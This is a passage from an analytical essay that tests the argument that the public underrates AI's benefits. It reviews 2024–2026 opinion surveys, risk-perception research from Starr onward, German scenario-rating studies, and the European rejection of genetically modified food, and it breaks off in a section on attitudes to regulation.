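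Experiments could show how much people underrate AI's benefits because they don't notice them. A screening programme could tell a random half of its patients that AI had helped read their scans, and later ask everyone how much AI benefits them. If the informed half gave much higher answers, the others must have been overlooking a benefit they already had. A small difference would be harder to interpret, since some patients might trust a scan less once they knew AI had helped read it.

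To test whether AI's benefits are scarce or just unnoticed, researchers could give chatbots and training to a random selection of workers who don't use them, and time their work instead of asking them to estimate the time saved. Training matters because 83% of AI users who got it from their employer save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of other users. If the workers who got faster came to see AI as beneficial and the others didn't, then people notice benefits well enough when they have them. If many workers got faster but still reported no benefit, the gains are hard to see. Researchers should also check whether workers get to keep any of the time they save, because someone who finishes an hour early and is immediately given another hour's work could truthfully say that AI has done nothing for them.

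## Which benefits the public sees and values

Surveys only partly support the first premise of the missing-benefits argument, that the public sees few concrete benefits from AI. More Americans expect harm than good from AI overall, but most see at least moderate benefits, and about three in ten say chatbots already make them more productive. The benefit they most often expect is better medical research, which few of them can have noticed in their own lives.

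### How the choice of answers changes the result

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by the research website Our World in Data, compares five US surveys of opinion about AI. All five used random samples, one by dialling random phone numbers and the others through panels recruited at random, mostly by mail. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, a fifth of young American adults called the Holocaust a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its own random panel, 3% agreed.

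Pew ran one of the five surveys. The others are a Bentley University poll described in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March Quinnipiac University Poll, and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026).

| Survey (all 2026) | Sample | What it asked about AI | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
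| Pew, June | 3,488 | More excited or more concerned about its growing use in daily life? | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | More good or more harm? | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | Positive or negative for the US over ten years? | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 34% | Not offered | 55% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society? | 42% | Not offered | 57% |

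In every survey, more people answered negatively than positively. But the positive share averaged 38% in surveys where people had to take a side and only 12% in those that offered a middle answer. The negative share differed by half as much, averaging 56% without a middle answer and 43% with one. A middle answer therefore seems to attract mostly people who would otherwise have been mildly positive. Strong feelings about AI are mainly negative. In the October poll, 17% called it "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

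This comparison isn't a clean test, because the five questions also differ in other ways. Pew asks about feelings, for example, and someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still feel more concerned than excited. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of the sample.

The answer options matter when people quote these figures. Gallup found that 52% of Americans think AI does equal amounts of good and harm. A man who plans his meals with a chatbot but worries that AI will take his daughter's job might give that answer. Another 9% think AI does more good than harm, so 61% think it does at least as much good as harm. A headline that quoted only the 9% would be accurate, but it could give the impression that the other 91% see nothing good in AI.

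### Benefits people report now

In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults to rate the benefits and risks of AI separately. This distinguishes people who see large benefits but even larger risks from people who see no benefits, which a question about whether AI is good or bad overall can't do.

| Rating for society (June 2025) | High | Medium | Low | Not sure |
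|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | 25% | 41% | 18% | 15% |
| Risks of AI | 57% | 26% | 6% | 11% |

Two-thirds of Americans saw at least medium benefits. About 15% rated both the benefits and the risks as high. People who saw high benefits were no less likely than the whole sample to see high risks (60% compared with 57%).

These ratings could include benefits that people only hope for. The best evidence on benefits they already have comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted that February. Thirty percent of adults said using chatbots helps their productivity at least a little, and 5% said it hurts. The figures were 28% and 5% for how informed they are, and 21% and 11% for creativity. Only 8% said chatbots make them happier, and slightly more people said chatbots hurt their relationships than said chatbots help.

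About half of adults don't use chatbots. Among those who do, roughly 61% said chatbots help their productivity. Most Americans don't report this kind of concrete benefit, mainly because so many of them don't use the tools.

### Hope for medicine, little for household bills

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people what impact they expected AI to have in 13 areas over the next ten years. In February and March 2026, it asked 1,330 people about seven of the areas. In June and July, it asked only about the other six. The two samples are very similar because 1,241 people took part in both surveys. The last two columns compare people who had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month with people who hadn't used it at all.

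| Area | When asked | Positive | Negative | Positive, frequent users | Positive, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Spring | 57% | 16% | 72% | 31% |
| Education and skills | Summer | 29% | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Government services | Spring | 24% | 31% | 36% | 12% |
| Creative arts | Spring | 22% | 43% | 29% | 17% |
| The economy | Spring | 19% | 38% | 28% | 8% |
| Mental health | Spring | 17% | 48% | 23% | 9% |
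| The environment | Summer | 15% | 48% | 21% | 8% |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 14% | 38% | 18% | 8% |
| Accuracy of online news | Summer | 12% | 51% | 19% | 7% |
| Jobs | Summer | 12% | 58% | 16% | 7% |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 11% | 61% | 13% | 9% |
| Privacy and data security | Summer | 6% | 69% | 7% | 6% |
| US competition with China | Spring | 5% | 43% | 7% | 5% |

Medical research was the only area in which more people expected AI to have a positive impact than a negative one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) calls it "a bright spot". The summer survey can't show whether this optimism lasted, but views of AI's overall impact on the country barely changed between the two surveys.

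Household utility costs are different because families see the bill every month. Only 14% expected AI to help with them, although 26% weren't sure, perhaps because the link between a chatbot and an electricity bill isn't obvious.

The wording may partly explain the very low figure for competition with China. Some people probably took a "positive" impact on competition to mean a friendlier rivalry. ABC News reports that 30% of people in the October poll saw a big chance that AI's growth would lead to US dominance in the technology.

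That poll also covered three other possible benefits. Among Americans, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive, and 13% that it would create many new jobs. By contrast, 52% saw little or no chance of many new jobs, and 38% saw little or no chance of higher productivity.

People were much more likely to see high risks: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater inequality. 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, almost the same as the share who saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. These two answers aren't quite equivalent, because a "big chance" means the event is likely, while someone might call even a 5% risk of extinction "high" given the stakes.

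### Cures and clinics

People are less hopeful about AI in medical care than about AI in medical research. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 59% expected AI to do more good than harm for "medical advances", and 24% expected more harm. In March 2026 it asked about "health care" instead, and 43% expected more good while 45% expected more harm. Most of the difference probably comes from the new wording rather than a change in opinion, because the share expecting more good fell by only four or five percentage points for day-to-day life and education, where the wording stayed the same.

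*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) also found the public divided over whether using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment would improve patients' health. It reported that 37% expected better health, 36% expected worse, and most of the rest expected little difference. Asked about their own care, 60% were uncomfortable with AI doing such tasks and 30% were comfortable.

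Expectations also differ by income. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. Richer people may expect AI in addition to a good doctor, while poorer people may fear getting it instead of one, though Yam and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Even so, most people don't want to keep AI out of medicine. In the same survey, 78% were open to AI translating for patients, most of them only if a person reviews the result. The March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to imagine that AI had been proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% wanted both. The Swedish breast-screening trial used roughly this arrangement, combining AI with radiologists.

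### What people name unprompted

Because a list of possible benefits can suggest answers people would not have thought of themselves, Kennedy and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings in their own words. Of those who rated AI's benefits as high, 41% mentioned efficiency, such as getting through dull tasks faster and having more time for other things. Another 23% mentioned expanding what people and technology can do, including faster progress in science and medicine.

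People who rated the risks as high most often said that AI would erode human skills and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves (27%). Others mentioned false information (18%), losing control of AI (17%), and crime or other malicious uses (11%).

Only a quarter of Americans rated the benefits of AI as high, so those who did so because of efficiency make up about 10% of all adults. About 15% of adults rated the risks as high because of eroded skills. These percentages leave out the large group who rated the benefits as medium, because the survey didn't ask them for reasons.

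The most common hope and the most common fear are closely related. A chatbot that writes a student's essay saves time by sparing the student the practice. About a third of those who rated the benefits as *low* also gave the erosion of skills and connections as their reason. For them, a faster and more capable chatbot might make things worse. This is a problem for the missing-benefits argument, which assumes people will welcome a benefit once they notice it.

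Only 1% of people named medical or health care AI when Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February 2026 what type of AI they think of first, while 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. So although hope for medical research is widespread when a pollster mentions it, it may have little influence on how people feel about AI the rest of the time.

### Good for me, bad for society

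Americans are more likely to say AI is good for them than to say it is good for society. In October 2026, 50% called it good for them personally and 42% called it good for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), so at least 8% think it is good for them but not for society. Gottfried and colleagues found nearly the same gap even though they offered a middle answer. In their survey, 23% expected AI to have a positive effect on them over 20 years, and 16% expected it to have one on society.

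The same gap appears for harms. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

People may judge their own lives from experience and the country from the news, which reports disasters more often than time saved. If so, the gap would suggest that they underestimate AI's benefits to others. But both judgments could also be right. A job applicant may benefit from a chatbot that writes cover letters, while employers receive so many that they stop reading them.

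The question of whether AI is good for people personally doesn't measure only their experience, so the result doesn't show that half of the public has a concrete benefit from AI. Among Republicans, 57% called AI good for them personally, while 55% of Democrats called it bad for them. Yet in Annenberg's summer survey, about a third of each party used AI frequently. Democrats may use AI for less helpful tasks or have more vulnerable jobs, but it seems more likely that many people answer partly from their general opinion of AI. Feelings about President Trump, who has championed the industry's data centres, could also affect their answers.

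### Whether using AI changes minds

Frequent users are much more positive about AI than other people. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one, compared with 9% and 54% of non-users. The April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll found an even larger difference in expectations for day-to-day life. Of those who used AI tools "very often", 74% expected more good than harm, compared with 20% of those who never used them.

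Frequent users may not be more optimistic about AI because they have experienced its benefits. The largest difference between them and non-users, 41 percentage points, is over medical research, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day learns almost nothing about whether AI can find new drugs. Frequent users probably differ from non-users in other ways that make them optimistic, such as greater interest in technology or higher incomes. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 62% of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% of those in households earning under $50,000. The richer group was also twice as likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life.

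Frequent users of AI are roughly as worried as non-users about some risks. In Annenberg's survey, 57% of frequent users and 58% of non-users expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 69% and 68% expected it to be bad for privacy. Even if using AI shows people its benefits, it may not remove these fears.

Trends don't suggest that wider use makes the public friendlier to AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as many people were getting their first useful chatbot, ChatGPT. From 2024 to 2026, concern stayed almost the same while the share using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% (Gottfried and colleagues), though Pew changed the wording of the question about use.

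But these trends are weak evidence that use has no effect. New users since 2024 make up only 16% of adults. If all of them had become as positive as Annenberg's frequent users, a gain of 20 percentage points over non-users, the positive share of all adults would have risen by about three points. Bad news about jobs could easily have offset that rise.

Young adults are a clearer exception. People under 30 are more likely than those over 65 to use AI frequently (37% versus 21% in Annenberg's summer survey), but only about half as likely to expect it to have a positive impact on the country (11% versus 21%). Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Young people have more of their careers ahead of them, so they may have more to fear from AI at work, even if they find it useful today.

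Following the same people over time is the best way to separate the effect of using AI from differences in who chooses to use it, short of giving chatbots to randomly chosen non-users. Annenberg interviewed almost all of its sample twice, so it could check whether people who started using AI between the two surveys became more positive than those who didn't.

### Experts and other countries

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public. When Pew surveyed about 1,000 of them in the United States in 2024, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

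Experts know more about what AI can do, and they may be right about its future. But most of them also chose to work on AI and earn a living from it, which is a large concrete benefit that the public doesn't have. The gap fits the missing-benefits argument, but it could also exist because experts know more, or because optimists are more likely to become experts.

People in parts of Asia view AI much more favorably. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that people in English-speaking countries and Western Europe are more likely to say AI is not worth the harm it does to the environment.

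Some of the difference may come from who answers the surveys. Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries where many people have poor internet access, its respondents tend to be richer and better educated than the population. In the United States, richer and better-educated people are more positive about AI, and if the same is true elsewhere, these surveys overstate the enthusiasm. This bias probably can't explain the whole gap of 44 percentage points. People in fast-growing economies may also have seen technology improve their lives more, or they may trust their governments more to control it. The surveys don't show whether people in these countries get more concrete benefits from AI.

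Australians' views are more like Americans'. In 2026, 34% said that AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its risks, down from 45% in 2024, while 64% said the reverse (Lowy Institute, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Australians also judge AI less harshly when they think about themselves, but 61% still said in an October 2025 text-message survey that AI creates more problems than it solves for them personally (Roy Morgan, 2025).

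### What people expect and what they want

Most of these surveys ask what people expect AI to do, but people can expect a benefit without valuing it much. One person may be sure that AI will make everyday tasks easier and barely care, while another may see only a small chance that AI will cure her son's illness and want that more than anything else AI could offer. Pollsters would count the first person as seeing a benefit and might not count the second, though the second would probably accept far more risk.

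There is little evidence on how much people value the different benefits of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users how much money they would accept to give up their chatbots. This measures how much users value their own tools, but not how much they value medical research or lower bills, and it leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI.

Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans what role AI should play in different areas. They found that 74% wanted it to have at least a small role in weather forecasting, 70% in searching for financial crimes, and 66% in developing new medicines, while 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. The support for forecasting is encouraging for those who want to make AI's benefits more visible, because AI already contributes to better storm warnings and few people know it. But no more than about a third of Americans wanted AI to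 have a big role in any of the areas, and people can approve of a use in a survey without having to give anything up for it.

To measure properly how much people value AI's benefits, pollsters would have to ask them to choose between those benefits. They could describe two versions of AI's future, one with faster progress on cancer and higher electricity bills, the other with slower progress and lower bills, and vary the details at random. The choices would show how much of one benefit people would give up for another, and whether the 57% who expect AI to help medical research would pay higher electricity bills for that help.

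Kennedy and colleagues asked one question about missing out on AI. They found that 21% of Americans were highly concerned that reluctance to use AI will make people miss chances at a better life, while 40% had little or no concern about it. By comparison, 51% were highly concerned that using AI will make people worse at doing things on their own. The question about missing out concerned people's own reluctance, so it doesn't show how they would feel about a law that delayed a new medicine.

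## Whether perceived benefits make people accept risk

The second premise of the missing-benefits argument is that perceived benefit determines how much risk people accept. Researchers have studied this for more than 50 years, mostly with older technologies such as nuclear power. People who see more benefit in a technology generally like it more, but it is much harder to show that seeing a benefit makes them accept the risk, especially when they can't choose whether to face it.

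A benefit could make people willing to take a risk they recognise, or it could make the risk seem smaller to them. For example, one woman knows that driving is dangerous but drives anyway because she has to get to work. Her neighbour loves driving so much that he underestimates the danger. Both accept the risk, but she would welcome a cheap device that made cars safer, while he might see no need for it.

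### From behaviour to questionnaires

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk is acceptable from how people behave. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with estimates of their benefits in dollars. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had already found an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. If so, the risks people live with show which risks they accept.

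Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people should tolerate about eight times as much risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial. By the same rule, a public that noticed only a tenth of AI's benefits would accept a thousandth of the risk. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, such as eating food preservatives.

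Both rules depend on his assumption that people had accepted the risks, but people may not have known about them or had any say. A profitable industry can also afford to fight safety rules, so high benefits could go with high risks even where the public objects.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues directly asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, motorcycles and nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others rated the risk of death. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. They could also say that a higher risk would be acceptable. Dividing the perceived risk by the answer gives the acceptable risk. If motorcycles have a risk score of 50 and people want them to be five times safer,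 the acceptable risk is 10.

In half of their judgments, people said the activity should be safer, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. The results better supported his claim about benefits, since people accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. But the correlation was only 0.42 among those who had first rated risks and 0.31 among those who had first rated benefits. Perceived benefit therefore accounted for about 10% to 18% of the variation in acceptable risk.

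The questionnaires also suggested that Starr put too much weight on whether a risk is voluntary. According to Slovic and colleagues, it also matters whether a risk is familiar, controllable, well understood, fairly shared and potentially catastrophic. The more dread a technology evoked, the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it. By these standards, extinction caused by AI is one of the least acceptable risks.

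The link between benefit and acceptable risk may not be reliable. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans and found correlations of −0.12 and −0.19, neither significantly different from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of the 30 items and a below-average benefit, yet participants on average wanted little or no reduction in the risk. Some may have been thinking of a right to own guns, which the risk and benefit ratings don't measure.

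But the repeat was a weak test. Participants called the existing risk acceptable in two-thirds of their judgments, compared with 40% in 1978. For those judgments, the formula makes acceptable risk equal to perceived risk, which had no clear relationship with benefit in either study. With only 30 activities, the repeat could also easily have missed a modest correlation by chance.

### One feeling behind two judgments

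Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic's *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994) found that people who considered a technology more beneficial tended to consider it less risky. This pattern depended heavily on whether they felt favourably towards the technology overall. Psychologists explain it by the affect heuristic, in which one overall feeling shapes both judgments. In reality, one might expect high risks to go with high benefits, because risky technologies that do little good tend not to survive.

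The 1978 study and its repeat may have missed this pattern because different people rated risks and benefits, and each group was told to ignore whichever one it wasn't rating.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, students rated the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, some of them under time pressure. They expected students in a hurry to rely more on their feelings, and the inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits was stronger among those students.

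In another experiment, students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading one of four short texts, which described the benefits as high or low, or the risks as high or low. Students who read only that the benefits were high tended to lower their ratings of the risk, and those who read only that the risks were low tended to raise their ratings of the benefits. Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment with a much larger sample in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) and again found that information about either risks or benefits changed judgments of the other.

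Because the researchers controlled what people read, these experiments are good evidence that information about benefits can reduce the risk people perceive, at least for a few minutes. They don't show that people will accept more of a risk once they know its size. The effect could also come from reasoning rather than feelings, since a reader who learns that nuclear power is extremely useful might reasonably guess that governments wouldn't rely on it if it were very dangerous.

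If the affect heuristic is right, making AI's benefits visible could help companies win people over by making AI seem less risky too. But a frightening story about AI could make it seem less useful as well as more dangerous, even to people whose own chatbot works as well as it did the day before.

Some people judge risks and benefits separately. Slovic and colleagues describe an analysis by Tiemann and Tiemann in which one type of person saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless, as the affect heuristic predicts, but another type saw some activities as both very risky and very beneficial. Many Americans seem to see AI as both risky and beneficial, judging by their answers when Pew asked about risks and benefits separately. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), based on a survey in China, questions the common assumption that trust leads people to accept AI by lowering the risk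 they perceive.

### 71 things AI might do

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 scenarios for what AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 scenarios on how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall, which the paper calls its value. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100 and averaged them for each scenario.

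Among scenarios with the same risk rating, those rated 10 points higher on benefit had a value about 7 points higher (β = 0.71). Among scenarios with the same benefit rating, those rated 10 points higher on risk had a value about 5 points lower (β = −0.50). The last column of the table shows the values predicted from these two weights.

| In ten years, AI... | Risk | Benefit | Value | Predicted value |
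|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 5 | 31 | 24 | 21 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 32 | 16 | 14 |
| independently drives cars | 36 | 22 | 4 | −1 |
| decides on medical treatments | 46 | 6 | −15 | −18 |
| creates valuable works of art | −11 | −38 | −16 | −20 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | −27 | −66 | −52 |

AI art shows why perceived benefits matter. People considered it safer than any other scenario except AI being humorous, but they also considered it useless and rated it negatively overall. In medicine, people liked the idea of AI making diagnoses but disliked the idea of it deciding on treatments, which they saw as both riskier and much less useful.

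Benefit still has more weight than risk after adjusting for how widely the ratings of each varied, with weights of about 0.67 for benefit and −0.45 for risk. Earlier research on nanotechnology also found that benefits mattered more. But the balance may differ between countries. *AI Perceptions Across Cultures* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared small samples of German and Chinese participants, and found that the Germans gave much more weight to benefits, while the Chinese participants weighed risks and benefits about equally.

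### Why 96% doesn't describe a person

Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in average value ratings across the 71 scenarios. Each average came from about 230 people, so the figure doesn't mean that perceived risk and benefit predict one person's view of a use of AI this accurately. Individual ratings of value varied widely, with a standard deviation of 58 points. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between people, leaving a typical error of only about 4 points in each average.

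A formula can fit the public's average judgments of AI without describing how any one person judges it. Suppose half of the public judges AI only by its risks and the other half only by its benefits. The averages would depend on both, so a formula that gave weight to both would fit them perfectly, even though nobody weighed one against the other.

Slovic and colleagues found a similar gap in data on older hazards. Across 30 hazards, the correlation between average perceived risk and average desire to reduce it was 0.81, but among individuals judging the same hazard, the correlation averaged 0.43.

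Brauner and colleagues also compared individuals, using each person's average ratings across their 15 scenarios. Risk and benefit accounted for 82% of the variation in value. That is still very high, but the questions overlap, because few people would call a development both useful and negative. Someone who dislikes AI could answer all three questions from that same feeling, and the answers would correlate strongly even if perceived benefit had no effect of its own.

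Some of the scenarios add to this problem because they already contain a judgment. Nearly everyone will rate misuse by criminals as risky, useless and bad, which makes the three ratings more closely related. People also seem to have answered quickly. On average, they rated an AI that destroys humanity as less useless than one that creates valuable art, and as less risky than one that administers justice. They may have rated its risk lower because they thought extinction unlikely, but that doesn't explain their rating of its usefulness. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments.

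The study also included no question about whether a risk was acceptable. A person can dislike a development and still think the government should allow it, or like it and want strict safety rules.

### What the experts added

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave the same 71 scenarios to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The comparison was later published in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). On average, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 compared with 35) and more benefit (15 compared with −5). Their overall view was still slightly negative (−4), but much less so than the public's (−20).

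| | Public, individuals | Experts, individuals | Public, scenarios | Experts, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of benefit | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Weight of risk | −0.36 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Variation explained | 82% | 55% | 96% | 92% |

When individuals were compared, benefit had about three times the weight of risk among experts and about twice the weight among the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily. But when scenarios were compared, both groups gave risk almost exactly the same weight. Experts who see more risk in AI than their peers do are only slightly more negative about it, yet experts as a group dislike risky scenarios as much as the public does.

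The experts are more positive than the public because they see more benefit and less risk, not because they weigh the two differently. If they had weighed their ratings of risk and benefit as the public does across scenarios, their average value would have been about +3, higher than the −4 they gave. This explanation fits the second premise, although the experts' enthusiasm for AI could also be why they see more benefit.

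Perceived risk and benefit were also less strongly correlated among experts (−0.30) than among members of the public (−0.64). People who know a technology well may rely less on a single feeling about it to judge both. If so, showing people AI's benefits might calm their fears less as they learn more about the technology.

### The case of genetically modified food

Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s is a harder test than a questionnaire, because people could act on their opinions. *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004), by George Gaskell and colleagues, challenged the usual explanation that the public overestimated the risks. Scientific assessments had found no special danger in GM food, so many officials thought better information about its safety would win people over.

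Gaskell and colleagues used interviews and an EU-wide survey to argue that the absence of benefits mattered more than fear in attitudes to GM food. Some people saw both risks and benefits and seemed to weigh them. Others seemed to reject GM food if they saw no benefit in it, and how risky they thought it was made little difference. Europeans were much more willing to accept medical uses of biotechnology, such as genetic tests and new medicines, even though these also carry risks.

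This explanation fits the products that caused the most controversy. In late 1996, American soya that tolerated a weedkiller began to arrive in Europe. It made farming easier but gave shoppers no benefit they could notice. Similarly, research on nuclear power in the 1970s found that supporters and opponents differed significantly in their beliefs about its benefits, but not about its risks.

But the survey can't show whether perceived benefits led people to accept GM food or acceptance led them to see benefits. People who disliked GM food for some other reason might have said it had no benefits, as the affect heuristic would predict. The comparison with medicine doesn't isolate the effect of perceived benefits either, because patients usually choose a treatment with a doctor's advice and may have no good alternative, while shoppers who refused GM soya could eat something else.

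### The tomato purée that sold

One GM food did offer shoppers a concrete benefit. In February 1996, the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled as genetically modified and cost less by weight than ordinary purée. It sold well, outselling ordinary purée in some shops, and customers eventually bought about 1.8 million cans.

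This is good evidence that some people will accept a GM food for a benefit as small as saving a few pence. But in August 1998, the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. Other scientists strongly criticised the research, but newspapers campaigned against GM food, sales of the purée fell, and the supermarkets stopped selling it in 1999. The low price was no longer enough to attract customers once they were frightened.

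A field experiment also suggests that benefits can change what people buy. For *Acceptance of GM Food* (2007), John Knight and colleagues set up roadside fruit stalls in New Zealand and five European countries. They offered customers organic fruit, ordinary fruit, and fruit labelled as genetically modified and free of pesticide spray, at varying prices. When the GM fruit was the cheapest, a substantial share of customers chose it, including in Europe. This comes closer than a survey to testing whether benefits make people accept risk, because customers had to choose what to buy. But the choice was a small personal purchase that anyone could refuse.

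### Other reasons Europeans said no

Distrust of the government is one rival explanation. In March 1996, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. Official assurances about GM food were less convincing after that. But the purée had gone on sale only a few weeks earlier and continued to sell well for about two years, so distrust didn't stop people from buying it.

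Labelling may have mattered more. Customers could see which purée was genetically modified and decide whether to buy it. Exporters mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, and the mixture went into many processed foods, so shoppers often couldn't tell whether they were eating it. Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk would predict more opposition to the soya, even if the two products had been equally safe and cheap.

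Benefits alone can't explain why American shoppers opposed GM soya much less than Europeans did, because they got no more out of it. Greater trust in food regulators might explain the difference, as might the absence of a recent scandal as serious as the one over British beef. Many Americans also didn't know that they were eating GM food.

Some objections had little to do with safety or usefulness. Gaskell and colleagues found in an earlier analysis of a 1996 European survey that people would tolerate some risk from biotechnology if they considered it useful and morally acceptable. But moral doubts acted as a veto, whatever people thought of the risks and benefits. AI may face similar vetoes. Making chatbots more helpful seems unlikely to change the minds of the many Americans who want AI to have no role in religious advice.

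### How AI differs from GM food

The most important difference between AI and GM food is that people already use AI. Europeans who rejected GM soya gave up nothing they valued. A ban on chatbots would take away something many people like, so AI could be more politically secure than GM food was. But many users would give AI up for very little money, so they may not fight hard to keep it.

The Annenberg survey suggests that using AI may not remove people's fears of it, and the German data are weaker evidence for this. People who felt more competent with AI saw more benefit in it (a correlation of 0.27), but the correlation with perceived risk was smaller (−0.18). Experience with AI may increase the benefit people see in it more than it reduces the risk they see.

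People can also welcome one use of AI and reject another, just as they can accept biotechnology in medicine but not in food. AI's uses are even more varied. Finding a chatbot useful may do little to change someone's view of AI in warfare or surveillance. A benefit would change opinions of AI as a whole only if it affected how people feel about unrelated uses.

People also can't individually avoid many of AI's risks. Shoppers can use labels to avoid GM purée, but an accountant can't opt out of competition from AI, and nobody could opt out of extinction. Some of the harm from AI is already happening, as criminals are using it to break into computers, whereas there is still no good evidence that approved GM foods have made people ill. Companies that promote AI's benefits will therefore have to respond to real harms as well as mistaken fears.

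### Benefit as one cause among several

Perceived benefits probably cause some people to accept more risk. The experiments on the affect heuristic show that telling people about benefits can lower the risk they perceive, and sales at the fruit stalls suggest that a benefit can persuade people to buy something they might otherwise avoid. The surveys are consistent with this but add little evidence of causation, because people who generally like a technology could give the same answers.

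But benefit is only one influence on how much risk people accept. Risk has considerable weight of its own in the German ratings, a food scare outweighed the purée's lower price, and moral objections can make benefits irrelevant. People who value AI's benefits may also want to limit how others use it. When Brauner and colleagues asked their participants to choose the most important aim of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, more than three times as many as chose any other aim.

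The premise that perceived benefits make people accept risk is most convincing for risks that people take for their own benefit. A woman who uses a chatbot at work accepts that it will sometimes be wrong, and she would probably put up with more mistakes from a more useful one. It doesn't follow that she would accept a greater chance of losing her job to AI, or of dying in a disaster caused by someone else's system.

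## Whether seeing benefits lowers support for regulation

The third premise of the missing-benefits argument is that people who accept more risk from AI want less regulation of it. Surveys partly support this. Americans who expect good things from AI are less likely to say the government has done too little to regulate it, but very few of them say it has done too much. In experiments, reading about AI's benefits lowers support for regulation slightly or not at all, while reading about its harms raises that support by more.

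### What optimists want

In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said too little. The figure was 83% among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 57% among those who expected an equal mix of good and bad, and 43% among those who expected it to be very positive.

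Suppose optimism caused all of this difference. If every American became as hopeful as the most optimistic group, the share saying "too little" would fall from 65% to 43%, but only 7% of Americans are that hopeful now. If instead the 22% who expect very negative effects came to expect an even mix of positive and negative effects, the share would fall by about six points, to 59%.

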